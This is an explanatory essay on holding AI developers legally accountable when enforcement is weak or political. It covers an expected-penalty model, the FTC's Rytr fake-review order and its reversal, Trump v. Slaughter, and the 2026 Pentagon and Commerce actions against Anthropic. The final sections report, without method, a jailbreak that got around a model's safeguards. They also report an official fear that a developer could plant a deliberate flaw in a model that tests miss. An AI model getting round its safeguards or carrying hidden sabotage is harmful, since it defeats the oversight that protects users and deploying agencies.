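# Holding AI Developers Legally Accountable When Enforcement Is Weak or Depends on Politics

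## Why a legal duty may go unenforced

An AI developer is legally accountable if breaking a legal duty leads to a consequence that a court, agency or private party can actually impose. Many of these duties are new. The European Union's AI Act began to bind the makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) that September, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. The strictest provisions apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, though each law sets its own thresholds of compute, spending or revenue. Their duties include reporting serious incidents to the authorities and describing in writing how they manage severe risks. Older law on consumer protection, fraud and negligence also applies to them.

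The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone detects, pursues and penalizes in practice. Every field of law has one, since no agency catches every violation. AI developers' conduct is often invisible from outside the company, and the companies matter enough to national politics that a decision to bring a case may depend on who won the last election.

### Six steps from violation to payment

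A violation costs a company money only if a legal duty covers the conduct, someone detects the breach, decides to act on it and proves the case, the law attaches a penalty, and the company pays it.

A legal duty may go unenforced because the law's wording lets a developer conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the duty doesn't apply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines AI systems that a developer uses only internally, for instance to write code or run research, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. It found that, as of January 2026, SB 53 and the RAISE Act covered internal use, but through terms such as "extensively" that neither law defines. Under the EU rules, the developer itself judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. A federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only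 once a system leaves the company.

Detection is harder still. A public product generates complaints, press coverage and outside research, but outsiders learn about an internal system only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where the regulator keeps inspectors on site. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions on AI in the jurisdictions it covers name no means of detecting a violation. None of the national AI safety and evaluation institutes in that survey, including Britain's, has enforcement powers, so an institute with the skill to find a breach has to persuade another body to act on it.

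New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare case where people have measured compliance and enforcement. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to commission a yearly independent bias audit and post it online. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a violation from an exemption. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and the State Comptroller later audited its enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had also reviewed 32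 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

The difficulty of knowing whom to check applies only partly to AI, because there are thousands of employers but few frontier developers. The 32 files are more worrying, because the agency had the documents and still missed most of what the auditors found.

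Even if someone finds a breach and brings a case, careless testing is harder to prove than failure to publish a required document. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. A plaintiff would then have to show negligence while the industry's norms of reasonable care are still forming. The model's maker, the firm that customized it and the user who gave it a task may each blame the others. Anat Lior, another law professor, is more optimistic, arguing that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

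The penalty may also be too small to deter violations, especially when complying could expose a company to larger losses. Local Law 144 carries fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reasoned that lawyers may therefore advise a client that breaking the law is less risky than publishing the evidence.

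Finally, a legal duty may go unenforced because damages can't be collected. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant who is within the court's reach and can be made to pay. A foreign or anonymous developer may be out of reach, and a judgment-proof firm, one without the money to cover the damages, has little to fear from a larger award.

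### The expected penalty

Multiplying along the chain gives a rough measure of deterrence:

expected penalty = P(detected) × P(someone acts) × P(the case succeeds) × penalty collected

P stands for probability, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A company that cares only about money will comply when the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by violating the duty.

Suppose a hypothetical firm gains $20 million by skipping a required safety test. If the chance of detection is 0.5, the chance that the only available enforcer then acts is 0.4, and the chance that the case succeeds is 0.8, the firm has a 0.16 chance of being penalized. A flat fine of $1 million therefore gives an expected penalty of $160,000. That fine would not deter the firm even if enforcement were certain, because it is a twentieth of the gain. A fine of $1 million a day for 90 days raises the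 expected penalty to $14.4 million, which is a much stronger deterrent but still less than the gain.

If a second enforcer acts with probability 0.5, independently of the first, the chance that neither acts is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the chance that at least one does is 0.7. The expected penalty becomes $25.2 million, and the firm does better to run the test.

| Invented case | P(detected) | P(someone acts) | P(case succeeds) | Penalty collected | Expected penalty |
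|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fine, one enforcer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | $1 million | $160,000 |
| Daily fine for 90 days, one enforcer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | $90 million | $14.4 million |
| Daily fine, two independent enforcers | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | $90 million | $25.2 million |
| Daily fine, two enforcers with the same politics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $90 million | $18 million |

The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the enforcers acting independently. Suppose both answer to the same governor or president, and the added one acts in every case where the original would have acted, plus a few more. The chance that someone acts is then only 0.5, and the expected penalty of $18 million again falls short of the gain. When politics turn against a case, both enforcers drop it. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, a law review article defending overlapping authority, likewise says that overlap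 can correct errors and make up for scarce resources if the enforcers are multiple and diverse.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar calculation to India's data protection law. A firm complies when its compliance cost is less than ρ(F + L), where F is the fine, L is the reputational loss and ρ is the joint probability that a breach happens and that the regulator detects and punishes it. With a compliance cost of 10 crore rupees (100 million), a fine of 250 crore, a reputational loss of 100 crore and ρ at 0.15, not complying has an expected cost of 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of complying. Complying is cheaper at any ρ above roughly 0.03. These inputs are also illustrative, but unlike the flat fine above, this fine is already ample, and the regulator's ability to detect breaches is what limits deterrence.

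In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that certainty of punishment matters far more than severity, so money spent on monitoring may do more good than higher fines. They cite research from criminology, which may apply imperfectly to corporations because a legal department is presumably better than the average burglar at calculating an expected penalty.

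### Four causes of weak enforcement, and the opposite failure

An agency that brings no cases may lack money or expertise. It will then miss violations by political allies and opponents alike, and a larger budget should help. But money is not always the whole problem. The Comptroller's auditors faulted New York City's agency for failing to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which was available to help.

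A legal duty may also go unenforced because of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the formal theory to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery because a few companies have far more at stake in a rule than each voter does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists the usual channels: the industry knows more than the regulator, staff move back and forth between the two, and companies influence which questions reach the agenda. AI regulation seems prone to capture because the technology changes fast and a few firms hold much of the knowledge and money.

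Still, people allege capture more often than they demonstrate it. According to the conclusion of a Tobin Project volume on capture, past claims were greatly exaggerated and defenses are widespread, including judicial review, the press and public comment on proposed rules. This objection is fair for rules that an agency writes, but it is weaker when capture leads an agency not to act, because judicial review is then mostly absent.

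Elected officials can also direct enforcement openly. *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that told the US Attorney General to prioritize criminal cases against people who use AI to break into computer systems. The Justice Department also runs a task force that challenges state AI laws, in part on grounds of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Voters elect presidents partly to change priorities, and a president may sincerely favor light regulation of AI, so such direction need not involve capture. But a duty whose enforcement lapses with each change of administration is a weak basis for a company's long-term plans. How far a president can direct enforcement depends on the president's power to remove the heads of agencies.

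When penalties are too small to matter, by contrast, a competent and willing agency can win in court, and the company will pay the fine and carry on as before. Giving the agency more staff would not help much. The caps on fines in state AI safety laws raise this problem.

The opposite failure is selective enforcement, in which an official uses a legal power against one company and spares others that did the same thing, perhaps because the company criticized the government or backed an opposing candidate. P(someone acts) is then close to 1 for the disfavored firm and close to 0 for its rivals. Because the penalty no longer depends on conduct, a developer might sensibly spend more on political goodwill and less on testing. Both failures are possible because officials have enforcement discretion, the freedom to decide whether, when and against whom to bring a case. A reform that only gives officials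 more power can therefore reduce non-enforcement but make selective enforcement worse.

### Why US courts rarely order an agency to act

American federal courts almost always refuse to intervene when someone sues an agency for failing to act. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death had petitioned the Food and Drug Administration, arguing that states were using drugs for lethal injection that the agency had never approved for that purpose. The agency declined to intervene. An appeals court found the refusal an abuse of discretion, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

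The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs lawsuits against federal agencies, exempts matters "committed to agency discretion by law" from judicial review. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume this exemption covers an agency's refusal to enforce. An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win and whether its resources would do more good elsewhere, and judges are poorly placed to reassess those judgments. A refusal also coerces nobody and gives a court less to examine than an enforcement action does. The choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive.

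Congress can overcome the presumption by giving courts guidelines to apply, as it did in a labor statute that says the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation in a union election. In a footnote, the Court left open whether the presumption applies when an agency's general policy amounts to abdicating its responsibilities. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the outcome but thought the presumption contrary to the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce and defer to any reasonable explanation. Under his approach, the agency would usually still win, but it would have to give its reasons.

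The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Texas* (2023) added an obstacle that arises before a court considers the statute. Texas and Louisiana sued over federal guidelines that set priorities for immigration arrests, citing laws under which the government "shall" arrest certain noncitizens. The Court ruled eight to one that the states lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court order can remedy. The states did bear costs, but the majority said federal courts have not traditionally recognized one party's interest in the prosecution of another.

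Under these two cases, if a federal agency received proof that a developer had skipped a mandatory test and did nothing, the word "shall" in the statute would probably not be enough to let a worried citizen sue. Congress would have to name who may sue and authorize judges to order enforcement, and in *Texas* the Court declined to decide whether even that would satisfy the Constitution. It also left open the case of an agency that had wholly abandoned its task. Otherwise it pointed to political checks on the decision not to enforce, namely congressional oversight, budgets, Senate confirmations and elections.

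Under US law, a company that the government singles out for enforcement can usually get a hearing in court, while people harmed by too little enforcement usually cannot. The company is the object of the action, so its standing is seldom in doubt, and the majority in *United States v. Texas* noted that courts do hear claims of selective prosecution. But the hearing may come too late to protect the company, since an investigation can frighten off investors long before a judge rules.

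Price (2016), in *Law Enforcement as Political Question*, argues that officials remain legally bound to execute the laws faithfully even where judges cannot make them do so. He distinguishes policies that set enforcement priorities from policies that in effect license what the law prohibits. On that view, an AI regulator could pursue the most dangerous violations first and leave the rest for later, but it could not announce that developers were free to disregard the rule.

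### Public and private enforcers

In public enforcement, a government body brings the case. In the United States, the main federal enforcers are the Justice Department, which has criminal and civil powers, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair or deceptive business conduct. Each state also has an attorney general, a chief legal officer, usually elected, who can sue companies on the public's behalf. The National Law Review describes these state officials as especially important for AI because they can use general consumer and privacy law even where no AI statute applies. In August 2025, 44 of them jointly warned AI companies about child safety. Congress can demand documents and testimony but cannot fine anyone. In Europe, the European Commission and national authorities handle public enforcement.

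Private enforcement lets someone outside government bring the case. An injured person may sue for damages under ordinary liability law, or under a statute that grants a private right of action, which lets private parties sue over violations. Local Law 144 grants job seekers no such right, so they depended on the city to enforce it. Some laws go further and allow citizen suits, in which a private party enforces a public regulatory law, or qui tam actions, in which a private person sues in the government's name and keeps a share of the recovery. Combining public and private enforcement is well established. *Public-Private Co-Enforcement Litigation* lists discrimination, consumer protection, the environment, antitrust and securities as fields where federal statutes let both agencies and citizens sue.

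*Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* argues that public enforcers are more politically accountable and make more coherent policy, while private enforcers know the harm first-hand. It also argues that using both lowers the risk of capture, since neither politicians nor industry can easily silence every possible plaintiff. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* reports scholars' warnings that relying heavily on private suits leads to inconsistent results and excessive deterrence. Private plaintiffs in federal court must also show an injury to have standing. Someone harmed by a chatbot can do this, but someone whose only complaint is that a laboratory skipped a safety test generally cannot, so private suits work better for harm that has happened than for risk.

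Having several enforcers does not automatically mean that more violations are pursued, either. Dishman, in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions*, observes that American enforcers tend to converge on the same large, wealthy companies, often over the same events, when ideally they would pursue violations that others miss. Frontier developers fit that description well. A highly publicized incident at one of them may lead to action by a dozen attorneys general and a class action, while no one pursues the same company for a test it quietly skipped.

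## The Federal Trade Commission: a dropped order and the end of its independence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices AI companies mainly through Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Congress designed the commission to be partly independent of the White House. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They also had for-cause removal protection, which meant a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In December 2025, after the White House told it to review its past orders, the commission canceled one against an AI company. Six months later, the Supreme Court ended the removal protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

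### The case against Rytr

Rytr is a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the service drafted 43 kinds of text, from emails to story plots, and earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. One option, "Testimonial & Review," generated product reviews after the user picked a language and a tone and typed in a few keywords. When someone entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo," the tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner, describing reduced shedding and a shinier coat.

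The commission's better evidence was the number of reviews. Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate as many as they liked, and 24 of them had generated more than 10,000 each. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, too many to reflect one customer's own purchases. Another generated over 83,000 for moving and packing services.

The commission brought two charges. The first was that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, which courts have long held violates Section 5. The second was unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The commission alleged that the review tool had little or no legitimate use, and so almost no benefits to weigh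 against the injury.

The FTC announced the case in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of actions against five companies. Three of the other cases concerned schemes that promised easy income from AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, said the actions showed there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books," as reported in PYMNTS's *FTC to Settle Complaint Against Rytr for Enabling AI-Generated Reviews*.

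Rytr accepted a consent order, a binding settlement in which a company agrees to an agency's conditions, usually without admitting fault. The order banned it from selling any service dedicated to or promoted as generating reviews, for 20 years according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Consumer groups supported the case. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the commission to approve the settlement because the tool would probably fill the market with fraudulent reviews, and Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that fake reviews reward dishonest sellers at the expense of honest ones. The commission made the order final on December 16, 2024, five weeks before the presidency changed hands.

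The vote was three to two. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had opposed the case from the start. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the commission hadn't identified any published review that Rytr had generated, let alone a false one. Earlier means-and-instrumentalities cases mostly concerned products that were deceptive in themselves, such as clothing falsely labeled as wool, or misleading sales material that a supplier had written. Rytr's tool could also help an honest customer with a first draft. If possible misuse were enough for liability, Ferguson argued, the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too. He accepted that supplying a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses can break the law, but only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive.

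Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, concentrated on unfairness. She argued that the commission had assumed users posted the drafts unedited, although Rytr offered up to three versions to compare, a feature of little use to people who posted drafts without reading them. She also thought a complete ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law. She objected most broadly to using settlements for untested legal theories. A small company may settle because litigation is expensive, so no judge examines the theory, and other companies then change their behavior as if it were law.

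The dissenters had a point about the missing reviews. Investigators could presumably have searched the web for some of those texts. But the comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil maker has no record of what its customers write. Rytr had records of, for example, a subscriber generating thousands of reviews for a business whose name matched the subscriber's email address. A complaint based on what Rytr had reason to know might have met Ferguson's test, but the commission didn't plead one.

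### The reversal

President Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 calling for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July. The plan directed the FTC to review all its final orders and "where appropriate, seek to modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation." A second instruction, which Reed Smith also describes, covered investigations the commission had opened under President Biden.

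By December 2025 the commission's only members were Ferguson, now its chairman, and Mark Meador, both Republicans. On December 22 they voted 2-0 to set aside the Rytr order entirely, ending its 20-year ban after a year and six days.

Most of the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* is legal argument. The commissioners listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means of deception: it wrote the deceptive marketing material itself, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. They found that the 2024 complaint fitted none of them. On unfairness, they found that the complaint did not adequately allege that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to, and did not seriously weigh the tool's benefits.

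Building on their legal reason, the commissioners argued that the order would not protect consumers because it corrected no violation, so any burden it placed on AI innovation was undue. They did not estimate that burden. It can't have been very large for Rytr, which had withdrawn the review tool before the FTC announced the settlement and could still sell the other 42 kinds of text. The commissioners were more concerned about the signal to other developers, and quoted Ferguson's earlier warning that the case risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle."

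Nobody in the proceeding argued for keeping the ban. The commission may reopen an order when the facts or the law have changed or when the public interest requires it. The company normally gets notice and 30 days to answer, but Rytr waived those rights and agreed to the cancellation. Shoppers whom a fake review might mislead were not parties, and a consumer group would have struggled to get a court to review the decision under the standing rules in *United States v. Texas*.

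Such reversals are also rare. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), found that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and had nearly always modified the order instead of canceling it. A modified Rytr order might have capped the number of reviews per subscriber. But under the commissioners' reasoning, Rytr had broken no law, so there was no basis for even a modified order.

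The Rytr case is poor evidence that political pressure made officials abandon a case they believed in. The timing does suggest that the president ordered the agency to drop a penalty, and the commissioners cited his plan as the occasion for their review. But Ferguson had published nearly all of the same legal arguments in September 2024, before the election and ten months before the plan. The case is much better evidence that a consent order may last only as long as the majority that approved it. A company negotiating with the FTC can now reasonably consider waiting for the next administration instead of settling.

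### The rest of the commission's record

The commission kept enforcing the law against fake reviews and against technology companies. According to Reed Smith, about half an hour after announcing the Rytr reversal, it announced warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews. In its press release on the reversal, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. The commissioners cited the FTC's January 2025 order against DoNotPay as an example of such enforcement.

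The same commission also obtained a far larger penalty, a $2.5 billion judgment that a federal court entered against Amazon in September 2025 under a law on online subscriptions. A Democratic commission had filed the case in 2023, and a Republican one finished it. The case wasn't about AI, but Amazon is a large AI developer with considerable political influence. That month the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to provide information about how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, but orders of that kind don't impose penalties.

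The reasoning in the Rytr reversal may matter more to frontier developers than the order itself did. A general-purpose model almost always has legitimate uses, so it will rarely count as inherently deceptive. On the commission's current view, a developer would therefore be liable for a customer's deception mainly when it knew or had reason to know about it. This rule is sensible for simple tools such as pencils, but it discourages AI companies from monitoring their customers, because a developer that monitors closely learns more about misconduct and is more exposed to liability than one that keeps no records. The commission could reduce this problem by treating developers that deliberately avoid looking as having "reason to know."

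### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The commission had only two members in December 2025 partly because President Trump had fired two others. When he took office that January, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He made Ferguson chairman, and Khan resigned, as is customary for a former chair. That left two members from each party. In March, while the Senate was still considering a replacement for Khan, Trump fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

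Slaughter sued and won in the district court, because the Supreme Court had decided almost the same question about the same agency 90 years earlier, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a commissioner whom the previous president had appointed. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It accepted that a president may dismiss purely executive officers at will, but held that this rule didn't cover FTC commissioners because the agency was partly like a legislature and partly like a court. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies whose leaders had similar protection from dismissal.

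On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires that president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. A president needs subordinates to do that and, in Roberts's view, can answer to voters for their conduct only if he can remove them. Roberts found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld the firing of a postmaster.

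The Court decided the case based on the FTC's powers. The agency administers about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges some cases itself, and sues for civil penalties in federal court. Roberts called all of this execution of the law and saw no need for the word "quasi". He noted that the Court had conceded in 1988 that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive even in 1935, and that it had refused to extend the precedent in 2010 and 2020. Slaughter replied that Congress had relied on the old rule. Roberts answered that this was the problem, because an agency that escapes the president's control tends to fall under the influence of Congress, and voters no longer know whom to blame.

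Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution contains no general rule on removing officers, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had settled the matter by creating independent commissions to keep presidents from using regulators to punish enemies or reward allies. Using the FTC as it then stood as her example, she also argued that the other safeguards fail without removal protection. Despite a limit on seats per party, the president could fire every commissioner from the opposing party, and could end a seven-year term at any time.

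Much of the disagreement is about history, but part of it is about what will happen next. Roberts expected clearer accountability, while Sotomayor feared favoritism. She conceded that neither side could be certain which would follow, and argued that this uncertainty was a reason to leave the choice to elected politicians.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave in place a lower court's order that Lisa Cook stay in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her case continued. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 after a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud. The majority held that the Federal Reserve Act entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did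 not meet that standard.

Roberts, who wrote both opinions, distinguished the two agencies by their history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, influenced the money supply and were largely free of presidential control. The founders knew that even a suspicion of political meddling could ruin a currency. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as continuing that tradition and the FTC as having no comparable predecessor.

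Sotomayor agreed that the Federal Reserve deserved protection but asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. Her objection is hard to answer using only the reasoning in *Slaughter*, because the majority treated the power to seek penalties as a core part of executive power, and the Federal Reserve can secure civil penalties of up to $1 million a day. The distinction therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight one gives to the two early banks.

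Congress probably can't create an independent federal AI regulator by placing it inside the Federal Reserve, because Roberts added in a footnote that the Court was not approving new powers remote from monetary policy. *Slaughter* leaves some room for bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress could perhaps create a board, protected from dismissal by the president, that examines AI incidents and publishes its findings, much as a crash investigator does. The decision to sue would still belong to someone the president can dismiss, so some reformers would move more of the checking to private verifiers.

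The job security of staff below the commissioners is also uncertain. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't directly address lower-ranking officers and career civil servants, but that it could be used to argue that a president may remove them too. If courts accept that argument, a president could dismiss the lawyers who investigate a case as well as the officials who vote on it.

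### Whether independence had made a difference

There is a good case that *Slaughter* changed little. Presidents already chose the FTC's chair, and since the outgoing chair customarily resigns, they could usually expect a majority soon after taking office. The Rytr order was issued and later dropped along party lines. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, observed in a separate opinion that such agencies had never escaped politics or even presidential influence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had no removal protection in its statute but still operated with considerable independence. That suggests much of the independence usually credited to law came from custom. Independence also only ever covered part of the government. The Commerce Department, which acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, has always answered to the president.

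Independence from the president also did not keep politics out of enforcement. Maria Correia's *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014) compared American companies by their campaign contributions and lobbying. Companies with long-standing political connections were, on average, less likely to face SEC enforcement, and they paid lower penalties when they did. The comparison can't fully separate influence from other advantages, since a company that lobbies well may also employ better securities lawyers. But it fits Roberts's claim that independent agencies were insulated from the president but not from politics.

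The firings may have affected the Rytr vote, however. Holyoak had left the commission by December 2025. Slaughter and Bedoya had both voted for the original case. If they had still been on the commission and had held to their position, they would have tied Ferguson and Meador two to two, and the ban would have survived at least until the Senate confirmed a third Republican. So removal protection might have delayed the reversal, though probably not for the rest of the president's term.

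A commission with members from only one party also loses its dissents. *Why Dissenting Statements by FTC Commissioners Matter* counts 101 dissents from 2019 onward and 34 in the previous five years. Some of that increase is surely partisan theater, but a dissenter sees the confidential file and can tell the public what is wrong with a decision, which outsiders can't easily do. In their Rytr dissents, for example, two minority commissioners identified the gaps in the 2024 complaint, and they later turned their objections into the commission's position. No Democrat was on the commission in 2025 to examine the reversal in the same way.

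The most serious effect may be on commissioners from the president's own party. Before the ruling, an appointee who wanted to investigate one of the president's friends, or who refused to investigate one of the president's critics, could rely on a fixed term. Now the president can replace that person. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court accepted that fear of dismissal affects conduct, reasoning that an official who could lose office over any alleged misstep would consider that risk when voting. The majority was writing about central bankers, but the same reasoning presumably applies to commissioners.

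This effect will be difficult to measure. A commissioner who drops an investigation to avoid being fired leaves no public record of the reason, and outsiders can't distinguish that decision from an honest judgment that the evidence was weak. A pattern of selective enforcement that tracked companies' relations with the White House would be better evidence than a fall in the number of cases, which wouldn't be conclusive.

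Gorsuch's concurrence welcomed the ruling but described that danger at length. A business that has lost the president's favor might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but then face a hostile FTC rule and a prosecution for a crime that a third agency had defined. Separate commissions previously held those powers. Congress could take some of them back, but a president can veto the attempt, so recovering powers that a simple majority gave away may now require two thirds of both houses. Gorsuch would have the courts limit how much lawmaking and judging Congress may hand to agencies. Those limits would restrain a vindictive president, but also a future FTC that wanted to write strict rules for AI developers.

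## The Commerce Department's 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful Claude models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later and has not published its reasons. The case is hard to judge mainly because another department had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since February.

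### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to remove its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses," according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

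On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

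Congress created the designation in 2010 so that the Pentagon could exclude suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage sensitive systems. No US company had received it before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures that month and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed with uncontradicted evidence that it can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier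 than other opaque AI models. The government's only remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which it justified partly by the company's criticism of it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against speech and had denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand. She also cited a March 4 email, sent the day after the formal designation, in which the memo's author told Amodei they were "very close" to a contract.

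Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion under a 2018 law on procurement security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found ample support for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

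The two rulings differ mainly in how far they trust the Pentagon's judgment of the facts. Katsas worried about how Anthropic designs a model, and the company's lack of access to deployed copies doesn't fully answer that concern. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests could miss a deliberate flaw. At the hearing in May, another judge in the majority, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every other supplier's model, though. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation by arguing that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to forbid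 a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

### Voluntary testing, then an order

In April Anthropic released a model called Mythos to selected organizations only, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and then design a framework for developers to submit models voluntarily. The government would get access up to 30 days before release. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, but industry leaders objected that the longer wait would help China, according to the free-market think tank R Street. The final text disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for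 new models.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is built on the more capable Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it. Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that they sent the order when this failed, and that Anthropic says officials never told it why they wanted a pause.

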